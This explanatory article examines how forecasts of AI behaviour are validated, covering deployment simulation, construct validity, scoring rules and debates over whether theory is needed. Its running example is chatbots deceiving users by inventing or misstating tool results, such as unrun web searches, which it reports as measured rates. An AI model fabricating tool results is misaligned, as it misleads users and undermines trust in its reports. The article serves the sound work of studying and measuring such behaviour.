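# Validating predictions of AI systems' behaviour, with and without a settled theory

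## Predicting an AI system's behaviour and checking the prediction

Companies that build AI systems try to estimate how a new system will behave before they release it to the public. One such question is how often a new chatbot will deceive its users about its tools, for example by reporting the results of a web search that it never ran. No one can observe the answer in advance, because the chatbot has no users yet, so the company has to forecast it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made a forecast of this kind at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They expected the model GPT-5.4 Thinking to misstate or invent tool results in 198.2 of every 100,000 replies, and in a sample of real conversations they found a rate of 206.8. The rate for the preceding model was 65.0. (GPT-5.4 was already in use when they fixed the final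 forecast, but they had not yet looked at the data on its behaviour.)

A match this close could come from a sound method or from luck. Validation means telling the two apart by checking whether a forecast is accurate enough about the real system for its intended use. Astronomers who forecast an eclipse can rely on an established theory of how planets and moons move. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no settled theory, meaning an explanation of their behaviour that specialists broadly accept and that yields predictions for new conditions. Researchers disagree about how far forecasts can be trusted without one.

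The predictor is whatever forecasts an AI system's behaviour. It is distinct from the system it forecasts, and may be a person, a formula, a program or another AI system. A candidate is an AI system being assessed before its release.

### Kinds of predictor

The simplest way to predict a system's behaviour is to extrapolate from its test scores. The developer runs the system on a set of tasks and assumes that it will do about as well elsewhere. Evaluators often look for dangerous capabilities this way. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes how they design proxy tasks for a harmful activity and then act on whether the system can do those tasks.

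A fitted trend draws on data from several systems. The analyst plots, say, test accuracy against the computing power used in training, fits a curve to the points and reads off the value for a system that does not exist yet. Trait measurement assumes that a system has some lasting property, such as honesty or reasoning ability, whose level will show in many situations. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026), for instance, examines an instrument for scoring language models on nine dimensions of cognition.

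In a simulation of use, the evaluator places the candidate in conditions that resemble its future work and counts what happens. *Toward a public science of model behavior* treats these simulated environments as a core part of any behavioural evaluation. Williams and colleagues obtained their figure from deployment simulation, in which the candidate replies in conversations that earlier users had with an older model. An AI system can also make the forecast, about its own answers or another system's. *PredictaBoard* (2025) uses the word "assessor" for an outside predictor that estimates the probability that a given language model will answer a particular question correctly.

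Some predictors give more fine-grained answers than others, and the difference matters to users. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5%, though only some of them are predictable. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so passengers can use a simple formula with that single input to decide which trips to avoid. Another car fails in fog. Two more require a formula with both inputs, and no simple formula in those inputs works for the last two. These formulas map road conditions directly to success or failure, without describing the car's software.

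### Validation, verification and tuning

Engineers and climate scientists have long checked their computer simulations through verification and validation, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). Verification means checking whether the code carries out the intended algorithm and whether its output is close to the true solution of the model's equations. Validation means checking the simulation against the world, mainly by comparing its output with observations.

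Suppose a developer writes a program that draws 100,000 past conversations at random, feeds them to the candidate system and counts the deceptive replies. Verification should catch a bug that makes the program draw only short conversations. Even when the program works as designed, the forecast may be wrong if next month's users bring longer tasks than last month's did. Only comparing the forecast with the system's behaviour in real use will reveal that error.

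Tuning means adjusting a predictor until it fits data already known. Earth scientists call this calibration, but forecasters use that word for the agreement between predicted and observed rates. A tuned predictor can fit well because its errors cancel. Suppose the program that labels replies as deceptive (the grader) misses half of all deceptions, and the developer doubles every estimate to match last year's hand-checked figures. The forecasts will look right until a new model deceives in some way that the grader catches more easily, and then they will be far too high. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, doubts that verification and validation can be cleanly separated, because modellers sometimes choose equations partly to offset errors that the computation introduces.

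A fair test therefore needs held-out data, which the forecaster uses only to test the predictor, not to build it. Williams and colleagues, for example, compared their own forecasts with rival forecasts, one of which used a straight line for each type of misbehaviour. The line related, on logarithmic scales, a model's score on a set of difficult prompts to its rate of misbehaviour in real use. Each line had two adjustable numbers, and they had only three earlier models to fit it to. Such a line can easily pass close to three points by accident, so a good fit to those models is weak evidence that the line predicts well. They tested the lines on GPT-5.4, which they had not used to fit them.

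Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes testing developers' own predictions in the same way. A developer would see the results of an initial set of tests, receive a description of a further set, and predict whether the system will succeed on each new test, without being able to run the system. A developer who is right about half the time on these yes-or-no questions has done no better than random guessing, which would suggest that they don't understand well how the system's behaviour carries over to new tasks.

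The coin in this example is a baseline, a simple forecast that a predictor must beat to show that it adds anything. Chan also suggests a more demanding baseline, the predictions of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power behind it. For a new release of an existing product, the obvious baseline is "no change from the last release". For deception about tools, that baseline was 65.0, too low by a factor of more than three, so the forecast of 198.2 was useful. If the older model's rate had been 200, the same forecast would have added little.

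### Construct, predictive and external validity

Tests of AI systems are often said to measure a property that no one can observe directly, which psychologists call a construct. The idea that researchers must show that a test measures its construct goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's work in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

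Suppose a test of a chatbot's honesty about its tools has 500 prompts in which a search tool returns an error message, and the score is the share of replies in which the chatbot admits that it found nothing. The test has construct validity to the degree that this score measures honesty. A chatbot could instead score well because it apologises for everything, or badly because it fails to notice error messages, which is incompetence rather than deceit. An evaluator would therefore check that the score correlates with other measures of honesty (convergent evidence) and is largely unrelated to measures of other things, such as reading comprehension (discriminant evidence).

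Predictive validity is the degree to which the score forecasts a later outcome, such as whether chatbots that do well on the 500 prompts deceive fewer users after release. External validity is the degree to which the result holds outside the test conditions, for instance in other languages, several hours into a long task, or with a calendar or a database instead of a search engine. A difference between the conditions during testing and during use is called a distribution shift.

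Some papers, such as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), count predictive success as part of the evidence for construct validity. This section treats them separately because a test can have one without the other. If chatbots that apologise for everything also happen to deceive less, an honesty score that rewards apologies will forecast well without measuring honesty. The forecast will fail once that correlation ends, for example when a developer trains the apologies away. A test can also measure honesty well in its own setting, such as after a failed search, but predict little about real use because users seldom encounter that setting. Repeating the test doesn't help much, since, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can return the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover.

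Combining results can also mislead. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates the claim that scores relate to a construct, such as honesty, from the claim that the construct predicts an outcome in a specified population, and examines what justifies combining the two claims. Suppose there were good evidence that the 500 prompts measure honesty and that honest chatbots deceive fewer of a bank's customers. This would not establish that the score predicts how often a chatbot deceives programmers.

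Evaluators rarely check whether AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure what they are meant to measure. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), few if any have had this construct validity tested, so checking a new benchmark against an established one may only compare one invalid measure with another. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly under half had no reported validation.

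A predicted rate can match the observed rate even when both are wrong. Williams and colleagues had an AI model grade replies both in the simulation and after release. They reused graders that had passed earlier checks, but acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect. If a grader misses half of all deceptions in both places, the predicted and observed rates will agree, but both will be half the true rate.

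### Scoring a forecast

If a developer predicts 10 failures per 100,000 messages and then observes 15, the multiplicative error is 15 divided by 10, or 1.5. The usual convention is to divide the larger rate by the smaller, so predicting 15 and observing 10 gives the same error, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. A rate of zero would make the ratio meaningless, so Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count and one to the sample size before dividing.

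This measure does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, and the difference may matter a great deal to a decision. Chan observes that underestimating a system's dangerous capabilities may harm society more than overestimating them, but he adds that a regulator who punishes only underestimates will encourage developers to exaggerate.

Researchers also report the correlation between predicted and observed rates, which can be misread. The table shows invented forecasts for three behaviours, each checked against a sample of 100,000 replies.

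| Behaviour | Predicted cases | Observed cases | Multiplicative error | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.3 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 100 | 300 | 3 | 130 |

If every forecast is a third of the observed rate, the correlation between forecasts and observations is still 1, because the two rise in exact proportion. A predictor can achieve a high correlation by ranking common behaviours above rare ones, which is easy when the rates span several orders of magnitude. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, even though one of them was too low by a factor of 21.

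The multiplicative error has a blind spot of its own, since it is 3 in every row. Yet if behaviour A really occurred once in 100,000 replies, a sample of that size would contain three or more cases about 8% of the time, so the miss could be bad luck. Three hundred cases where the forecast was 100 could not be. A likelihood score captures this difference by measuring how improbable the forecast made the actual count. For a predicted rate p and K cases among N replies, the loss is

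−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. The last column of the table gives the loss beyond that of a forecast which had named the observed rate exactly. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster can expect the best score by stating the true rate, and so gains nothing by shading the estimate up or down.

A drawback of likelihood scores for safety work is that a forecast could be badly wrong about a rare, grave behaviour with little effect on the average. In the table, behaviour C alone accounts for about nine tenths of the total extra loss. It is therefore sensible to report the multiplicative error for each behaviour alongside the score.

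The loss also means little on its own. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Even a forecaster who knows this exactly will have an average loss above zero, because single tosses remain uncertain. The forecast's loss therefore needs to be compared with that of a baseline, such as predicting no change from the previous release. If a forecast predicts 10 failures among 100,000 messages and 15 occur, its extra loss is about 1.1. If the previous release had 14 failures per 100,000, the baseline's extra loss would be only 0.03, making it the better prediction. If the previous release had 40, the baseline's extra loss would be 10.3, and the forecast would be much better.

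### Three meanings of "theory"

People who argue over whether such forecasts need a theory may mean any of three things by "theory". The first is an account of how the system produces its behaviour, such as how the chatbot's training or internal workings lead it to invent search results on some occasions and admit failure on others. The second is a definition of the construct, specifying what counts as deceiving a user about a tool and whether that includes honest mistakes. The third is the assumptions that link the sample to later use, such as that next month's conversations will resemble last month's.

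Forecasts differ greatly in how much they rely on theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that simulations in the physical sciences commonly start from an accepted theory of how their target works, which provides much of the justification for scientists' conclusions. Deployment simulation has no such theory of the chatbot, but it can still produce a numerical forecast because the candidate itself writes the replies. It does need a definition of deception clear enough for a grader to apply, and it assumes that old conversations are a fair sample of new ones. *Declare and Justify* argues that evaluators should make such assumptions explicit.

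An account of how the system works could help support the linking assumptions. Someone who knew why a chatbot invents search results could say whether an unfamiliar kind of task is likely to make it do so, whereas a record of accurate forecasts provides the most direct evidence about conditions like those it covers. The dispute is about which of the three a trustworthy forecast requires, and how settled it must be.

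Some researchers hold that a predictor is trustworthy once it has repeatedly beaten good baselines on held-out data, even if no one can explain why it succeeds. Others want a theory of the system first, at least for some questions. *When can we trust model evaluations?* says that judging a system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) probably requires understanding how it works internally, while behavioural tests may be enough to judge its capabilities. A third view is that no predictor is valid in general, and that one can judge only its adequacy for purpose, meaning whether it is very likely to achieve a stated aim for given users, methods and circumstances.

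## The view that tested predictions are enough

The simplest of the three views is that a predictor's record alone justifies trusting it. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Critics had complained that economists make implausible assumptions, such as that firms calculate exactly how to maximise their profits. Friedman replied that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test.

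One of Friedman's examples was an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles by eye and calculates instantly, though nobody believes he actually does this. In the passage, which the economics website Evonomics reproduces, Friedman argues that we have confidence in the hypothesis because players who could not reach essentially the same result as the formulas would not be experts. In the same way, someone might predict a chatbot's replies by treating it as if it wanted the user's approval. For Friedman, the test would be whether the forecasts come true, not whether a chatbot can want anything.

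Friedman counted a claim about the past as a prediction if the forecaster had not yet seen the relevant observations, which is how held-out data work. OpenAI's final forecast for GPT-5.4, fixed when the model was already in use, also counts as a prediction by this standard. Friedman also held that a theory must specify where it works, and that these limits are part of the theory and should be revised with experience. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum gives good results for a ball dropped from a roof but bad ones for a feather. The billiard hypothesis has limits too. If someone tilted the table by two degrees, a player who used the formulas could allow for the slope at once, while an ordinary expert would probably miss for a while.

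### Accuracy on unseen data as the criterion

Leo Breiman, a statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, turned a similar idea into advice for people who work with data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided his profession into two cultures. Members of the first assume a formula for the process that generated their data, estimate the numbers in it and check that it fits. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well. He guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he thought they often mistook conclusions about their formula for conclusions about nature. The usual checks of fit could miss even a badly wrong formula. When he simulated data with seven input variables, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved.

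Breiman preferred to set some data aside and see how well the model predicted them. He did this in two consulting projects. In the first, he tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles a day ahead from more than 450 weather variables, building the predictor on five years of data and testing it on two more. It raised too many false alarms, so he counted the project a failure. In the second, he predicted whether a chemical compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a pattern produced by breaking up its molecules. He built a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, from 25,000 compounds, and it was right about 95% of the time on 5,000 others. In both projects, he could judge the predictor from the test data without a theory of smog or of molecular fragments. The second project did use some theory, though, because he drew on chemists' knowledge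 of what chlorine looks like in a spectrum when he wrote the questions.

Breiman also argued against putting explanation first because many different models often predict almost equally well while disagreeing about which variables matter. With 30 variables, for example, there are about 140,000 possible equations that use five of them, and many will often have nearly the same accuracy. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data. An analyst who insists on finding the true explanation before making a forecast must then choose between explanations that fit the data about equally well. Giving up a readable explanation can also make predictions more accurate. On a standard letter-recognition problem, a single decision tree misclassified 12.4% of test cases, while a "forest" of many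 trees, whose combined vote is very hard to interpret, misclassified 3.4%.

Breiman still valued understanding. He recommended aiming for accuracy first and then trying to find out why the predictor works, because he thought an accurate model was a more reliable guide to the underlying process than an inaccurate one.

### The record of machine learning benchmarks

Machine learning researchers have widely adopted this criterion, and now justify most new methods by a better score on a public benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the practice to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA had funded ambitious projects in translation and computer vision, but its staff could not easily tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s, the agency turned to narrowly defined tasks with public training data. It scored every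 entry on data the entrants had not seen, which let officials compare programs without understanding how they worked.

Held-out scores can show just as plainly that models predict poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2017 challenge in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off. These scores were enough to show that the forecasts were poor, without a theory of adolescence. Concluding that such lives are unpredictable in principle would require further assumptions, for instance that the survey had recorded the facts that matter.

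The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He concedes nearly all of the critics' points, including that benchmarks invite gaming and that their scores transfer poorly. Statisticians recommended locking test data away, but machine learning researchers put them online and reused them for years. Hardt argues that benchmarks worked anyway, in the sense that the ranking of models holds up from one dataset to another. The clearest evidence comes from ImageNot, a noisy collection of images designed to differ from the ImageNet benchmark in everything but size. The main image-recognition designs of the ImageNet era, when trained on ImageNot from scratch, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

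When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019 by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking again stayed the same. This is a problem for using the record of benchmarks to support forecasts of AI behaviour. A ranking is enough for a developer who asks only whether a new release deceives users less than the old one, but a forecast of 198.2 cases per 100,000 replies is an absolute rate, and the absolute scores changed even between two nearly identical sets of photographs.

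Rankings of language models are also less stable than rankings of image classifiers. According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), rankings are stable only when all the models were trained on the same data. Language models are trained on huge and differing collections of web text, and Hardt acknowledges that a worse model may rank higher because it was trained on more material resembling the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also changes the models, so the resulting ranking applies to systems that nobody plans to release.

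### What a clean sample guarantees

The statistical argument for held-out testing is stronger than the historical one. Suppose a developer draws n conversations independently and at random from those that a chatbot will have in use, and observes no failure in any of them. Let p be the unknown share of all such conversations in which the chatbot fails. The chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean sample leaves reasonably open:

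(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were higher, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

The derivation doesn't depend on what goes on inside the chatbot, so it would apply equally to light bulbs, or to an outside predictor if "failure" means a wrong forecast. When some failures occur, a similar result, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to any error score between 0 and 1. With 10,000 independent cases, the average error in the sample will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true average at least 95% of the time, whatever kind of system produced the errors.

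One million clean conversations therefore put the upper bound at three failures per million, or about one in 333,000. That is impressive for a method that requires no insight into the system, but it leaves room for rarer failures. If a chatbot fails once in ten million conversations, the chance that a sample of one million contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The developer would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such failures. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of them daily.

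| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a one-in-ten-million failure would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that the developer recognises every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

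Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are sufficient for the guarantee. The sample must be large enough for the purpose, the test data must be independent of the system under test, and the cases must be independent draws from a single distribution. A developer breaks the second condition by fixing every failure in a sample and then presenting a run with no failures on the same sample as evidence. Analysts can break it unintentionally by trying many ideas on the same held-out data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this danger with a cartoon about jelly beans, in which anyone who tests enough colours for a link with acne will eventually find one by chance. Such reuse does not always invalidate the guarantee, but it can make the error bounds much wider.

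Dependence between cases is easy to overlook. Suppose the million conversations came from 10,000 customers who each sent 100 nearly identical requests, and that each customer's requests all succeed or all fail together. The developer then has only 10,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than it would be if all million conversations were independent.

### Whether the sampling assumption is a theory

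The hardest condition to meet is that test cases and later cases come from the same distribution. Breiman called this the one assumption made in the theory of algorithmic prediction, and Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that no one can test it directly. A critic can therefore argue that the view still depends on theory, because it needs this assumption.

Defenders can answer that this assumption is about sampling, not about how a chatbot works, and that good design can make part of it true. If a developer sends a random 1% of this week's conversations to a candidate, the random selection makes them representative of the week's traffic, whatever the candidate is like. The developer still relies on a linking assumption, in the previous section's terms, but not on an account of how the system produces its behaviour.

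The answer is weaker for next month's conversations. They will differ from this month's in many ways, and the developer has to judge which differences matter. Most people would ignore a change in the date but worry about a change in the length of tasks. That judgement rests on a belief about what influences the chatbot's behaviour, and the belief did not come from the clean sample. It may be modest and well supported by earlier releases, but the prediction depends on it more as the new conditions get further from the old ones.

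The statistician David Cox made much the same objection in a comment published with Breiman's paper. He accepted that a purely empirical method might be best for short-term tasks such as flood forecasting, where future conditions resemble the data. But he noted that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the process. Breiman disputed most of Cox's comment but replied "I agree" to this part. When another critic observed that things change after a test, Breiman answered that the modeller should collect data in the new setting and refit, which is sound advice when the first errors there do little harm.

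### The parallel with weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is an unusually good test of this view because it has a settled theory, and systems that do not use the theory now compete directly with systems built on it. A physics-based system starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A data-driven system is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state from the current one, with no equations of motion written into it. Meteorologists score both in the same way, by comparing the predicted temperature, wind and pressure with what happened, one day ahead, two days ahead and so on, and checking that the forecast beats simple baselines such as the seasonal average.

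In 2023 Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their data-driven system, GraphCast, was more accurate than the leading physics-based weather model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physics-based model, put its own data-driven system, AIFS, into daily operation alongside it in February 2025. The centre reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. These systems still depend on physical models, however. They learned from reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physical model, and they normally start from an estimate of the current atmosphere made in a similar way.

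One objection is that thousands of daily checks in today's climate are weak evidence of how a system will perform in an unfamiliar one. Sun and colleagues tested a version of this objection in 2025. They removed all strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) from the training data of a system called FourCastNet and then had it forecast Category 5 storms. It could not forecast them accurately. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the system forecast such storms there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other basins.

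There is some evidence on the other side. In 2024 Rackow and colleagues took three data-driven models trained on recent weather and started them from conditions in a pre-industrial climate and in a climate 2.9°C warmer than that. The forecasts remained skilful, although in the warmer climate two of the three models drifted back towards the cooler temperatures of their training data. Since nobody has observed the future climate, the forecasts for it had to be compared with a simulation based on physical theory.

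A weather service can also reply that it needs this year's network to forecast next week's weather, not the next century's. It learns within days how wrong a forecast was, and can retrain the network while the physics-based model keeps running. AI developers can imitate some of this by releasing a system gradually, monitoring it and withdrawing it if the forecasts fail. A fault as common as the invented tool results in GPT-5.4, at about 200 per 100,000 replies, would appear around 20 times in the first 10,000 replies. But if a grave failure occurs once in ten million conversations, developers may not observe it until it causes an accident. Developers also replace their models every few months, whereas the atmosphere obeys the same laws from one year to the next. A good record of forecasts about an old model is only indirect evidence about its successor.

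## The view that a theory of the system must come first

Accepted equations and a track record both support a physics-based weather forecast, but a developer who forecasts a chatbot's behaviour can rely only on a track record. Some researchers argue that this isn't enough, because a test result has no definite meaning, or cannot support conclusions about new conditions, until someone has a theory of what it is evidence for. Their arguments call for different kinds of theory, and only some require an account of how the system works.

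### How much a simulation inherits from physics

Winsberg (2003), in *Simulated Experiments*, asked what makes a physics simulation credible. One of his examples is a supersonic shock wave that passes through a bubble of gas and creates vortices. Experimenters can photograph this in a laboratory, but a simulation lets them try many more starting conditions. The modellers begin with the Euler equations, an accepted description of gas flow that ignores viscosity and heat conduction. They can solve these exactly only in very simple cases, so they divide space into a grid and time into steps, and a computer approximates the flow at each step.

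The shock is difficult to simulate because the properties of the gas change steeply within a region far thinner than any practicable grid cell. In an early solution, John von Neumann and his colleague Richtmyer gave the simulated gas much more viscosity and heat conduction than a real gas has, so that the shock spread over a few cells. A later technique, the Piecewise Parabolic Method, builds the flow from pieces that may differ abruptly where they meet. It needs a routine based on outside knowledge of waves to work out how the pieces interact.

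The Euler equations did not require the modellers to do any of this. Winsberg therefore argues that only some of a simulation's credibility comes from its governing theory. The rest comes from the history of its techniques. As with a microscope, people come to trust them over a long period in which their results agree with known data and pencil-and-paper calculations, or lead to successful predictions and working machines. Researchers had used the Piecewise Parabolic Method on laboratory gas flows, exploding stars and jets of gas in space, and each success made the next use more credible.

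The theory helps most where modellers have few observations, and a lack of observations is often why they run a simulation at all. Winsberg borrows a comparison from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A portrait may match a person's posture exactly, but nobody can use it as a mirror, because they would already have to know the posture to know that the portrait matched. A simulation is like the portrait if it is credible only where modellers have already checked it. Accepted equations help modellers go beyond those cases, because the equations also apply to gas flows that nobody has measured.

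Predictors of AI behaviour are not based on such equations. Even the straight lines that Williams and colleagues fitted do not follow from any theory of chatbots. By Winsberg's reasoning, a theory of the system therefore gives these predictors no credibility, and all of it must come from their track record. That record covers a handful of AI models, whereas modellers had been refining their methods for shock waves for about fifty years when Winsberg wrote.

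Some philosophers doubt that even physics simulations inherit much credibility from their underlying theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Symons and Ramón Alvarado point out that we don't trust someone to do mathematics well merely because we trust the rules of mathematics. We want evidence of that person's ability, and they think a computer program needs its own evidence too. If they are right, a simulation of a gas needs a track record as much as a forecast about a chatbot does. The equations would still help modellers judge their shortcuts. Von Neumann and Richtmyer knew what viscosity does to a gas, so they had some idea of what exaggerating it would distort.

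In this argument, a theory is an account of how the system works. The argument gives a good reason to want one, particularly for untested conditions, where Bellot, Richens and Everitt have derived limits on what can be predicted from behaviour alone. It doesn't show that a forecast for familiar conditions is worthless without a theory.

### What a test score assumes

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, call for a different kind of theory, one that specifies what an evaluator means by "capable". They contrast general-purpose language models with a program that screens patients for a disease affecting one person in 1,000. A program that declared everyone healthy would be right 99.9% of the time but useless, so doctors look instead at how many cases it finds and how many false alarms it raises. Doctors can choose the right measure because they know what the program is for. A general-purpose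 language model has no single job, and one benchmark question may require factual recall, a grasp of language and several kinds of reasoning. If the average score rises, it is unclear which of these has improved.

Most evaluators report the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Jo and Wilson argue that this simple average already relies on a theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century to interpret people's test results. Classical test theory assumes that

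observed score = true score + random error,

where the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to ability. Every question then counts equally. Item response theory instead gives more credit for success on harder questions. In its simplest common form,

probability of a correct answer = σ(aθ − b),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If θ and a are both 1, the test-taker has an 88% chance on an easy question (b = −1) and a 27% chance on a hard one (b = 2).

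Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a cognitive diagnostic model predicts that a pupil who has mastered only addition will get it wrong unless they make a lucky guess. A Bayesian network skill model adds links between the skills, so that mastery of one can depend on mastery of another.

All these theories treat mistakes as random once ability is taken into account, which is a poor assumption for language models, whose answers often change with the wording of a question. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for wording:

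score on a question = ability on that question + effect of the wording + random error.

A benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question. If that wording raises a model's accuracy by ten points, repeating it a thousand times will not reveal the effect. The remedy is to word each question in many ways, which assumes that the effects of natural wordings average out to zero.

They tested this on seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The eight tasks ranged from choosing the longer of two words to spotting sarcasm. For each question, the researchers compared accuracy over 20 attempts at the original wording with average accuracy over 20 rewordings. Accuracy on the original wording was up to about 15 percentage points higher or lower, and the direction depended on the model. On a rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than on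 the rewordings, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model scored higher. On a task about cause and effect, two smaller models beat larger models from the same families on the original wording but lost to them on the rewordings.

The effect was weaker in two larger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Their gaps were about 0 to 8 points when they recommended films and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these figures are only a rough guide to current systems.

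These gaps do not by themselves show that evaluators need a theory of capability. Someone who trusts tested predictions could treat wording as a sampling problem and test the system on prompts from real users, as deployment simulation does. The forecast then depends on the linking assumption that future users will phrase things as past users did.

That reply does not work for the other half of the demonstration, in which Jo and Wilson analysed the same models' answers under four theories. Simple averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model, which was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at sorting words into categories, had a lower ability score for sarcasm under item response theory because the sarcasm questions were easier.

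The two skill-based theories disagreed more. Several models were bad at recommending similar films. The cognitive diagnostic model could account for this only by lowering their scores for social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, so it could attribute many of the mistakes to gaps in that knowledge, and it gave the models markedly higher scores for social reasoning. Asking the same questions again could not settle which explanation was right. An evaluator would need different evidence, such as results from a social reasoning task that requires no knowledge of films.

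This is a good argument for using theory to define the construct, because anyone who reports a score for social reasoning has to decide which mistakes count against it. It doesn't show that evaluators need a theory of the system, since none of the four theories describes what happens inside a language model. It also doesn't show that the theory must be settled. Jo and Wilson say none of the theories is strictly better than the others, and they ask evaluators to disclose their choices on an Evaluation Card. The table shows the card's four entries, with possible answers for the earlier honesty test, in which a chatbot faces 500 failed searches.

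| Entry | What the evaluator should state | Possible answer for the honesty test |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of capability | What a higher score means | The chatbot admits more often that a search failed |
| Task structure | Whether the tasks draw on separate skills | It must notice the error message and then report it truthfully |
| Systematic variation | Which influences the test averages over and which it holds fixed | It averages over 20 wordings of each prompt, with no earlier conversation |
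| Robustness checks | Whether the conclusion survives under other plausible theories | Score noticing and reporting separately, and compare the results |

The entry on task structure could change a developer's decision, because overlooking error messages and concealing them need different fixes.

Jo and Wilson also consider the objection that a benchmark's main purpose is to predict what happens in real use. They agree that performance in use may be the final test of success and see a theory of capability as a complement to it. This concedes much to the first view. A bank that only wants to predict which of two chatbots will mislead fewer customers can check the prediction without deciding whether the benchmark score behind it measures honesty.

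### Assumptions built into data and benchmarks

Even a forecaster who makes no claim about honesty relies on some concepts. The philosopher Mel Andrews criticises the belief that machine learning lets scientists do without theory, which Andrews calls the theory-free ideal. Before a program learns anything, people have to decide what to record, how to categorise it and what to leave out, and they base these decisions on what they already believe about the subject. In the forecast for GPT-5.4, for example, someone had to decide that inventing a search result and misreporting a real one belonged in the same category, and a different decision would have produced a different rate. This supports the need for a definition of what a forecast counts, but the definition can be modest. Two developers can agree on which replies to label as deceptive while disagreeing about why chatbots produce them.

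Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that unstated assumptions in benchmarks gradually change what researchers mean by a capability. For example, a benchmark might define learning as improvement on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers then build systems that improve on that measure, and their success makes the definition look right. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Under Goodhart's law, the real goal stays the same while the measure drifts away from it, whereas Kalaitzidis describes the goal itself changing to fit the measure.

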